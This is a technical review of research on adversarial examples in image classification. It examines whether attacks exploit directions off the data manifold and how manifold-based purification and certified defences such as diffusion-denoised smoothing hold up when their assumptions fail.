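Regularisation and purification both assume that attacks work by moving an image off the data manifold. Almost every attacked image does lie off it, but so does almost any image after a small random change. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a class of CIFAR-10 pictures has about 20 intrinsic dimensions, in which case only about 8% of the length of a random perturbation runs along the manifold. A defender needs to know whether the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the manifold causes the error, and how much larger an attack would have to be without it.

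The evidence conflicts partly because nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural photographs. Some researchers use artificial images with a manifold they built themselves, and others learn an approximation from real images.

### Distance from the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) compared attacked images with the data manifold for both artificial images and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. For the artificial images, they wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. Six numbers describe each transformation, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional manifold. They searched over those six numbers to find the point on the manifold nearest to an attacked image. For EMNIST, they projected the attacked image onto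 the flat subspace spanned by the original image's 50 nearest neighbours.

Stutz and colleagues attacked images of artificial letters and EMNIST images using projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. For the artificial letters, the point on the manifold nearest to the adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the example's distance from the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. The EMNIST results were similar. They concluded that attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles.

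A random perturbation would give nearly the same result. These images have 784 pixels, so a random change keeps about 97% of its length after we remove the part that lies in a 50-dimensional subspace. The experiment confirms that attacked images are off the manifold, but it doesn't show that attacks move images in directions normal to it more than random changes do.

There is evidence of such a preference in embeddings. *GeoDetect* (2026), on detecting attacks against vision-language models, found that attacked images had CLIP embeddings with more of their energy in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. In its simplified model, the best attack on an embedding z gives

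z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z

where Σ is the covariance of clean embeddings and λ is a positive constant. The attack multiplies the component in a direction of variance s by λ/(s + λ). If λ is 1, a component with variance 9 shrinks to 10% of its size, while one with variance 0.1 keeps 91%.

### Which part of the perturbation changes the answer

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a geometric explanation of why normal directions matter. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the whole data manifold, a phase called clinging. In the next phase, called dimpling, training makes shallow dents in the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold makes dimpling easier because the dents can be shallower, but it also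 lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny step off the manifold. Training creates the large normal gradients in this model, whereas in the analysis by Melamed and colleagues they were left over from the random starting weights.

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders. For each image, they changed one latent number at a time, decoded the result, and treated the changes in the image as the local tangent directions. They then split ordinary adversarial perturbations into tangent and normal parts. On its own, the tangent part produced only 8% of the change in the network's scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

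They also ran attacks that could move only in tangent directions or only in normal directions. The table gives the average L2 length needed to change the answer. As a baseline, an attack confined to k tangent directions out of n would need to be about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one if the network's gradient had no relation to the manifold.

| Dataset | Tangent directions, of all | Unrestricted | Normal only | Tangent only | Tangent ÷ unrestricted | Baseline |
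|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Removing the tangent directions hardly hindered the attacker, while removing the normal directions made the attack four to six times as long. But only the CIFAR-10 ratio is above the baseline. Normal directions matter more mainly because there are 23 to 48 times as many of them, since the networks were not much more sensitive to a typical normal direction than to a typical tangent one.

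Tangent attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 1.87, slightly more than the 1.74 of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. A classifier that ignored every normal direction might therefore resist attacks of this standard size on many images. This is a rough estimate, because the CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars and a better attack might find shorter perturbations.

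*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that the boundary is close in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues found the shortest perturbation that changed the answer, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from each direction to the next, and the boundary was usually also close in random directions between these 50. If the manifold has about 20 dimensions, at least 30 independent directions in the 50-dimensional subspace for each image have no component tangent to the manifold. They also found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it.

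### Errors on the manifold

The best-known counterexample comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies points by which sphere they are on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

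Gilmer and colleagues then attacked this network without leaving the data manifold. After each gradient step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, which kept it on the same sphere and so in the same class. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

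They prove that this follows from the geometry of the sphere. If a model classifies a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and n is the number of dimensions. In many dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even errors gathered around one pole are near most points. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

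However, each sphere has 499 tangent directions and only one normal direction, whereas natural images have few tangent directions and thousands of normal ones. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors on the manifold. The result in 500 dimensions may therefore be weak evidence about a manifold with 20 dimensions.

Their check on MNIST also suggests that geometry alone does not explain why real networks are fragile. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the data distribution and was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was much more fragile than its error rate required.

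*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found that real images violate the assumptions behind impossibility results of this kind, because each class occupies a small region. Yet networks became more vulnerable as image resolution rose. On one dataset, increasing the image width from 64 to 400 pixels reduced the mean squared pixel change needed by a factor of 15 for untargeted attacks and 26 for targeted attacks. Targeted attacks still needed more than twice the mean squared change that untargeted attacks did. Higher resolution adds pixels faster than it adds meaningful variation, so a growing number of directions normal to the data manifold could explain this trend, but the paper does not establish the cause.

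Stutz and colleagues, like Malinin and Gales, regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors. They require the altered image to still belong to its original class under the true data distribution. They found such images by training a separate generative model for each class and searching over changes to the latent vector. These attacks were much harder than ordinary ones and made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

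They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. This is good evidence that the two kinds of attack have different causes, and that more natural data alone will not stop ordinary attacks.

Others consider on-manifold attacks a bigger threat. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two approximations of the manifold and found that, on real datasets, on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But success rates depend on the attack budget, and a small change in a latent vector can greatly alter an image, so the perturbation lengths that Shamir and colleagues measured are easier to compare.

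Imperfect generators do not seem to be the only cause of on-manifold errors. In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) estimated the manifold without a neural network. They measured distances between images relative to the local density of the data, linked nearby images in a graph, and derived smooth coordinates from the graph. This let them compute tangent directions and project altered images back onto the manifold of their class. They still found images that fooled a classifier, and could describe the changes in terms people understand.

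### Perturbations that carry information about the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge the idea that networks respond to perturbations arbitrarily. They define a useful feature as a function f of the image that correlates with the label y, which is either 1 or −1, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. The feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation with a small perturbation. Their main experiment had four steps:

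1. Choose a random target class t for each training image.
2. Use a targeted attack to alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as t.
3. Label the altered image t, so that to a person it looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network only on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% and ordinary training gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it was 87.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. In another version of the experiment, the target label depended on the original class, so that every dog might be labeled a cat. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, but the new networks were still 43.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. Since the only clues to the correct classes were in the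 perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the class of natural images.

Shamir and colleagues interpret the experiment differently. Suppose the original boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs. The attack pushes the cats down through it and labels them dogs, and pushes the dogs up through it and labels them cats. A new network that places its boundary just above the lowered cats and just below the raised dogs will have nearly the original boundary, so it will classify natural images correctly. They support this explanation with a diagram but no experiment that would distinguish it from the one based on features. They also say the two explanations may be compatible.

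A model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse shows how the two could fit together. Suppose that images of two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with variance σᵢ² in direction i. The most accurate classifier gives that direction the weight

μᵢ / σᵢ²

In the earlier example of dogs and cats, the outline x₁ was 1 or −1 and the faint texture x₂ was 0.05 or −0.05. If these values are class averages, with standard deviations of 1 for the outline and about 0.035 for the texture, the best weights give the fragile classifier x₁ + 40x₂. It is about 96% accurate, compared with 84% for the outline alone. Haldar and colleagues would call the texture direction off-manifold because its variance is so small, yet it carries more information about the class than the outline does.

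The earlier attack on x₂ gives a typical dog the texture of a cat but keeps its outline. In this model, the resulting image is about seven times as likely to be a cat as a dog. It is therefore not an adversarial example by the definition that Stutz and colleagues use, although a person who cannot see the texture would still call it a dog.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that exploit no useful features, and that a new network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able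 to learn good representations from them alone.

### Training against one kind of attack

If on-manifold and off-manifold attacks exploit the same weakness, training against one should protect against the other. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, using a dataset called On-Manifold ImageNet. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could produce. The resulting images all lie exactly on a known manifold, the set of images the generator can produce.

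They trained networks against pixel attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, against attacks that changed each latent number by up to 0.02, or against both. Training against both is called Dual Manifold Adversarial Training. They tested each network with 50-step versions of both attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
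| Against pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Against latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Against both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against latent attacks gave almost no protection from pixel attacks, and training against pixel attacks helped only slightly with latent ones. Training against latent attacks also raised accuracy on unaltered images, as we would expect if on-manifold examples are generalisation errors. Training against both kept most of each benefit and improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points under some attacks not used in training, such as artificial fog.

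The two attacks may differ in more than direction. A latent change of 0.02 may alter pixels by far more than 4/255, in which case we would not expect training on small pixel changes to defend against it. The latent attack may also have changed the true class of some images, since the generator was not specific to one class.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids the problem of changing labels by using a program that can recompute the correct label after any latent change. The program draws a curve from a latent vector, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. Each image has 3,600 pixels but depends on only 100 points in the plane, so the data manifold has at most 200 dimensions. This is much closer to the case of natural images than the spheres are.

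A network was trained on 66 million images and attacked in pixel space and in latent space. A second network was trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Latent, most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With Gaussian noise | Pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 92.84% |

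Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of latent attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, so a small budget probably doesn't explain why these attacks were weak. Larger attacks sometimes made the curves easier to classify. These results are the clearest evidence that a network can be accurate and fairly robust on its manifold but fragile just outside it.

They also measured each image's difficulty by its latent distance from the true boundary between the classes. In the ordinary network, pixel attacks worked on both easy and difficult images. The errors that remained after noise training tended to be on difficult images, where a person might also hesitate, as did the errors from latent attacks. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable.

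Noise training worked less well at higher resolution. With four times as many pixels, a perturbation has to be twice as long to produce the same average change per pixel. At that length (0.30), accuracy after noise training was 88.52%. The researchers do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the region around the manifold grows so quickly with dimension. Earlier work had found noise training much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

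### How thick is the manifold?

Kindermans and Staats describe noise training as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. This description shows how much depends on the manifold's assumed thickness. Suppose real images scatter around an ideal manifold with standard deviation σ in every normal direction. A normal perturbation δ then makes an image less probable by a factor of

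exp(‖δ‖² / 2σ²)

For a perturbation of length 0.15, this factor is about 6 if σ is 0.08 and about 10⁴⁹ if σ is 0.01. The same attacked image could therefore be fairly ordinary or practically impossible, depending on σ.

Sensor noise, compression and rounding give the set of real photographs some thickness. Rounding pixels to 256 levels moves an ImageNet picture by an L2 distance of about 0.44, three times the average adversarial perturbation of 0.149 that Shamir and colleagues measured. Such a perturbation is still extremely unlikely to arise by chance, because rounding errors are uncoordinated. Their standard deviation in any one direction is only about 0.0011, and the adversarial perturbation is about 130 times as large in its own direction.

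The estimated shape of the manifold matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction by the autoencoder, 26 times the length of an average adversarial perturbation. The mean squared error they report implies a distance of only about 0.55, but even that is longer than the perturbation. Their tangent directions may therefore describe a surface some distance from the real images. They also used 128 tangent directions, many more than the manifold's estimated 20 dimensions. With 20, the baseline ratio for a gradient unrelated to the manifold would be 12.4 instead of 4.9, and normal directions would look even more important.

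Some researchers use the term "manifold" much more loosely. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that ordinary attacks transfer poorly between models because they drift off the manifold. It tries to keep attacks near the manifold with operations as simple as resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels. These operations remove fine detail, but an image without fine detail can still look nothing like a photograph.

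### What a decisive test would need

A decisive experiment would need images as varied as photographs, made by a process that researchers control. A realistic graphics program could generate them from scene descriptions. Researchers could then calculate the tangent directions exactly and recompute the correct label after each attack, as Kindermans and Staats did for curves. They would have to decide in advance how much noise and rounding to count as natural, and measure tangent and normal attacks in the same pixel norm. Rendering the same scenes at higher resolution would increase the codimension without adding new kinds of variation.

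The most useful measurement for a defender would be robust accuracy under an adaptive attack when inputs are projected perfectly onto this manifold. High accuracy would mean that purification is sound in principle and that existing purifiers fail because they don't model natural images well enough. Kindermans and Staats take this view of earlier defences. High accuracy would also suggest that penalties on directions normal to the manifold could add robustness with little loss of accuracy.

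Low accuracy would mean that the projection too often returns an image of the wrong class, or that the classifier misclassifies too many natural-looking images. Athalye and colleagues found errors of the second kind among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A better generator would not fix the classifier's errors, but more labelled data or adversarial training along the manifold might.

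If attacks mostly exploit faint patterns that do predict the class, a defence can still suppress those patterns, but doing so lowers accuracy. The defender can't use a model of natural images alone to choose which patterns to suppress, because the patterns are part of natural images. The defender also needs an assumption about what people can see or care about. Ilyas and colleagues regard adversarial training as such an assumption, a prior about which features a classifier should use.

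## What happens when the assumed structure is wrong

Even if every attack moves inputs off the data manifold, a defence can fail because the defender's assumptions are wrong. A generative model may learn a manifold with the wrong shape or miss rare or new images, or the defender may have prepared for the wrong kind of perturbation. Some defences lose their guarantees when the prior is false, while others keep them but lose accuracy.

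### Generators that join separate classes

A typical generator draws its latent vectors from a single Gaussian, which covers one connected region. Because the generator is continuous, it maps that region to a connected set. So if natural images of different classes form separate pieces, the generator must also produce unnatural images that connect them.

Suppose class A lies on the line segment from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1) and class B on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A continuous generator maps a single number z to a point in the plane. Because it produces points in both classes, its first coordinate must take every value from −1 to 1. Say its range goes up the left segment, straight across the top and down the right segment. An attacker moves the natural point (−1, 1) to (−0.6, 1). Projecting onto the two class segments would undo the attack, but projecting onto the generator's range leaves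 the point where it is, because the range includes the line across the top. The classifier must then label a point in a region with no training data.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, extend this argument to noisy data. They consider the region where the data density exceeds a threshold. If the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, this region contains the whole manifold and splits into pieces with at most one class each. They prove that if a continuous generator's latent distribution is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are pieces, the generator gets the number of pieces wrong and then gives a high density to some point outside the true region.

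The claim about density holds only if there is a limit on how steep the generator can be. In one dimension, a continuous function can turn a single Gaussian into an exact mixture of two Gaussians by changing very quickly across the gap between them. If the generator in the example crosses the bridge as z goes from −0.01 to 0.01, only 0.8% of its samples land there, but a purifier that searches over z can still end up on the bridge.

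Jang and colleagues tested this on three sets of curves in the plane. For each set, they trained one generator without labels, using one fewer Gaussian than classes, and another with a separate Gaussian for each class. They then moved points on the curves by 0.2 at right angles to the curves, purified them, and measured how far they ended up from the original points.

| Curves | Average error, without class labels | Average error, one Gaussian per class |
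|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

If both distances use the same scale, a purifier that did nothing would have had an error of 0.2, the size of the perturbation, and the generators without labels had errors three to eight times as large. Some searches started near the wrong class and got stuck there, while others stopped on a bridge. The label-aware version also started a search in each class, so its results in the table reflect both a better shape and better starting points. In a further comparison with equal numbers of starts, it still gave decision boundaries that looked closer to those of a perfect projection.

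This remedy uses only the classifier's ordinary labels, but it assumes that each class forms one piece. Photographs of one class could form several pieces, and two classes could touch. The experiments also used only two-dimensional data. For high-dimensional data, the best evidence comes from Nguyen and Luu, who saw robustness collapse on film reviews when their generator did not separate the clusters.

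### How many examples a defender needs

A defender with the right shape in mind still has to learn the manifold from a finite sample. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out how dense that sample must be. Let r be the distance from the data to the best possible decision boundary, and let the attacker's budget ε be smaller than r. Suppose every point on the manifold is within δ of a training example of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is then correct throughout the tube of radius ε around the manifold if

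δ ≤ 2(r − ε)

They compare it with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right answer only within r of each training example. This training needs δ ≤ r − ε, or half the spacing. The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional manifold is proportional to 1/δᵏ, so halving the spacing greatly increases that number. For two parallel flat classes, they prove that the idealised adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, which is more than 1,000 times as many when k = 20.

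The codimension explains the difference. In many dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, at a distance of almost ε from the manifold. A ball of radius ε around a training example reaches such a point only if the point lies almost directly above the example. For a flat manifold covered by a regular grid of examples, the share of the tube inside these balls is at most

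π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · (√k / 2)ᵏ

where d is the dimension of the input space and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For k = 20 and d = 3,072, the limit is about 10⁻²⁰, even though the same balls cover the manifold completely. Nearest-neighbour regions do better because they stretch outwards in the normal directions.

These results assume that classes don't overlap and that the trained model may behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks behave better than this, and the best adversarially trained ones have robust accuracy above 70% on CIFAR-10 test images, which were not in the training set. A defender also can't easily exploit the advantage of nearest neighbours, because halving the spacing between examples on a 20-dimensional manifold takes about a million times as many images. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proposes a compromise that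 replaces the ball around each training example with its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that example than to any other. It reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST for its time and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

### What a smooth generator implies

The smoothness of the generator also matters. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g produces every natural image from k independent Gaussian numbers, and that a latent step of length t changes the image by at most L·t. If no class contains more than half the data, then for any classifier at all, the share of images that lie within η of a generated image with a different label is at least

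1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof relies on the fact that, for a Gaussian in many dimensions, any region with half the probability lies close to almost everything else. Gilmer and colleagues used a similar property of spheres.

Whether 2L is a small perturbation depends on k. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, which is at least √(k − 1). With L = 1 and k = 10,000, a perturbation of length 2 is 2% of the length of a typical image, so every classifier is fragile. With k = 20, it is up to 46%, and the bound does not rule out a robust classifier.

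Separate classes also weaken the bound. The generator that crossed a gap of width 2 while z moved by 0.02 has an L of at least 100, which makes the bound useless. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. They recommend low-dimensional, non-smooth generators.

### Rare and new images

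Let r now be the distance from a generated image to the nearest generated image with a different label. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that a classifier that first projects its input onto the generator's range resists every perturbation of that image shorter than r/2. This follows from the triangle inequality, because a perturbation of length ε leaves the projected image within 2ε of the original.

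This assumes an exact search, which Defense-GAN did not have, and that the generator can produce the natural image exactly. If the closest image it can produce is η away, the same argument protects only against perturbations shorter than

r/2 − η

where r is now measured from that closest generated image. As a rough guide, the tangent attacks and reconstruction error that Shamir and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 suggest an r of 1.87 and an η of 0.55, which leaves a protected radius of about 0.39. For a rare image that the generator reproduces badly, η could easily exceed r/2, and then there is no protection.

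A purifier that weighs images by their probability is also biased against rare ones. Suppose two images are a distance D apart and one is 1,000 times as common as the other. After adding noise of standard deviation σ to the rare image, an ideal denoiser will typically restore the common one if

D < σ · √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 3.7σ

With σ = 0.5, this applies to pairs less than 1.86 apart. Better training would not help, because the denoiser's output is already the best estimate from the available information. The purifier is even more likely to substitute something familiar when the training data contains no objects of that kind. MagNet and Defense-GAN could reject such inputs as too far from the manifold, but they would then also reject legitimate new images.

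Average accuracy can hide these weaknesses. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, studies how the vulnerable share of the data grows with the attacker's budget. Let m be the dimension of the manifold and b the dimension of the set of images where new vulnerability begins at a given budget. If the perturbation needed to fool the model rises as the β-th power of the distance from that set, then increasing the budget by a small amount t makes an additional share of the data vulnerable that is proportional to

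t^((m − b)/β)

In the ordinary case, b = m − 1 and β = 1, so the newly vulnerable share is proportional to t. If vulnerability begins in a rarer group of images with b = m − 3, the share is proportional to t³, so raising t from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies it by 1,000. A test on a few hundred images could miss the problem at the smaller budget and find it to be widespread at a slightly larger one. The theory has not been tested experimentally and assumes regular growth of this kind, but it gives a good reason to measure accuracy at many budgets, and separately for rare groups.

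### Guarantees that require concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale inputs with n dimensions to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of the data under L2 perturbations of up to ε, then for at least one class there is a set that contains 1 − δ of the class's probability but has a volume of at most

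C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹³³.

Reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by a tenth reduces its volume by a factor of about 10¹⁴¹, so a class that filled the smaller ball could still meet the theorem's condition of being concentrated. The theorem therefore doesn't show that robustness requires a low-dimensional manifold.

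For the opposite direction, Pal and colleagues need a stronger condition. Each class must have its own small set, and at most a share γ of any class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. This guarantee comes entirely from the prior. If the sets overlap, γ is large and the guarantee is weak. There is also no guarantee for rare images outside their class's set, which are counted as errors in δ. The proof doesn't give a general way to find the classifier.

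Pal and colleagues do construct one for data on several flat subspaces. It writes an input x as a combination Sc + e, where the columns of S are training images and e is the remainder, and minimises

‖c‖₁ + (λ/2) ‖e‖²

The first term favours combinations of only a few training images. The classifier identifies the images that determine the solution and takes a majority vote of their labels. Pal and colleagues prove that this set of images, and therefore the answer, stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input. The polyhedron extends without limit in any direction perpendicular to all the training images. For example, if all training data lie in the plane x₃ = 0, no change to x₃, however large, affects the answer.

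The classifier's answer is constant inside the polyhedron for any training data, but the prior determines whether that answer is correct and how far the polyhedron extends. Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, which would eliminate most of the directions in which the polyhedron extends without limit. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this subspace structure, and their analysis requires clean training points that lie exactly on the subspaces.

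The method was compared with randomised smoothing on MNIST digits scaled to an L2 length of 1. An attack confined to the polyhedron reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to below 10% with a perturbation of length about 0.4, while the new classifier still recovered the correct class. This comparison favours the new method because the attack could not leave the region that the method's certificate covers. For perturbations outside that region, smoothing gives a guarantee and the new method does not.

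### A certificate that survives a poor denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined randomised smoothing with a diffusion model. Their guarantee doesn't assume that the model has learned natural images correctly. The system handles an input in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Find the diffusion step with the same ratio of noise to image, and remove the noise in a single pass of the model.
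3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and return the most common answer.

If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, with p above 1/2, then no L2 perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. (On the diffusion model's pixel scale, both the noise and the radius are twice as large, so Carlini and colleagues halve the radius they calculate.)

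The proof works because a perturbation δ only shifts the cloud of noisy inputs. However the denoiser and classifier divide up the space, the probability of the most common answer stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes in place. This guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the data manifold or the quality of the denoiser, but it only ensures that the answer is stable. A good prior is still needed to make the answer correct. A denoiser that turned every input into the same picture of a cat would get the largest possible radius for every image, but the system would be right only about cats.

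Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the system estimates a lower limit from many noisy copies of the image. Even if all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, a limit with 99.9% confidence gives a radius of only 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 that radius is 0.95, so the system cannot certify any image at a radius of 1.

The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each system both classified correctly and certified. The "custom denoiser" row is for an earlier version of denoised smoothing that used a denoiser trained for the purpose.

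| System | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 1.5 | L2 2.0 | L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Best earlier result of any kind | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion model | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The custom denoiser and the diffusion model have the same mathematical guarantee, but the diffusion model certified more than twice as many images. Some of that gain comes from a stronger classifier trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0.

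Accuracy also drops when the denoiser expects the wrong amount of noise. With a denoiser trained only on noise of σ = 0.25, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 79.0% accurate at that level, but 16.2% accurate at σ = 0.5 and 9.8% at σ = 1.0. With a standard diffusion model, it was 85.5%, 72.3% and 44.8% accurate at the same three levels. The mismatched denoiser makes the system nearly useless at the higher noise levels, but its certificates remain valid.

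When the noise is heavy, even a good model may add features of another class. Running the usual random reverse process in full was worse than a single pass, because it filled in convincing details that were not in the original. A deterministic process with several steps did better than the single pass, raising one classifier's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%.

Computing the certificate is slow. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 picture takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor. The certified radii on CIFAR-10 are also well below the L2 length of a full perturbation in the standard L-infinity test.

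### The wrong kind of perturbation

Smoothing replaces the assumption about natural images with an assumption about the attack: that it adds a change of small L2 length. Many changes that preserve the meaning of a picture are not small by this measure. In a 32 × 32 colour picture whose left half is black and right half white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other, an L2 distance of 9.8. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover this change, although a person would barely notice it.

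Purifiers have the same problem. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies blur, occlusion by a patch, and distortion that shifts pixels. Each of these can be written as an added perturbation, equal to the new image minus the old one. But that perturbation can be so large that natural images of several classes lie within the same distance of the input, so a purifier that looks for a nearby natural image may choose one from the wrong class.

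Their method, NAPPure, models how the attacker made the image. If f(x, v) is the result of applying a change with parameters v to a clean image x, it searches for the clean image and the parameters together by minimising

E‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ φ(v) + λ₂ ‖x_adv − f(x, v)‖²

The first term is small when a diffusion model D can recover x from a copy with added random noise σn, which suggests that x looks natural. The second penalises extreme parameters. The third requires the clean image and the parameters to reproduce the input x_adv. For blur, v describes how neighbouring pixels mix. For occlusion, it describes the position, size and content of the patch. When f adds v to the image, the method reduces to ordinary purification.

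On a dataset of traffic signs, NAPPure had an average robust accuracy of 70.8% under these non-additive attacks, compared with 43.2% for ordinary purification and 33.8% for standard adversarial training. The improvement depends on a new assumption, that the defender knows the type of change in advance and only has to search for its parameters. NAPPure can combine several types in one model, but an attacker may still use a type the defender left out.

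Huang builds this dependence into the definition of robustness. A robustness claim must specify the property the model should preserve, the data distribution, how a perturbation's size is measured, and the means available to the attacker. The measure could be a norm, a perceptual distance or the effort of editing an image, as long as the size of a two-step change never exceeds the sum of the sizes of its steps.

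A guarantee under one measure carries over to another only if the two are related. For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers every L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. A one-pixel shift has no useful conversion because its L2 length ranges from zero on a plain grey picture to about 55 on one with alternating black and white columns.
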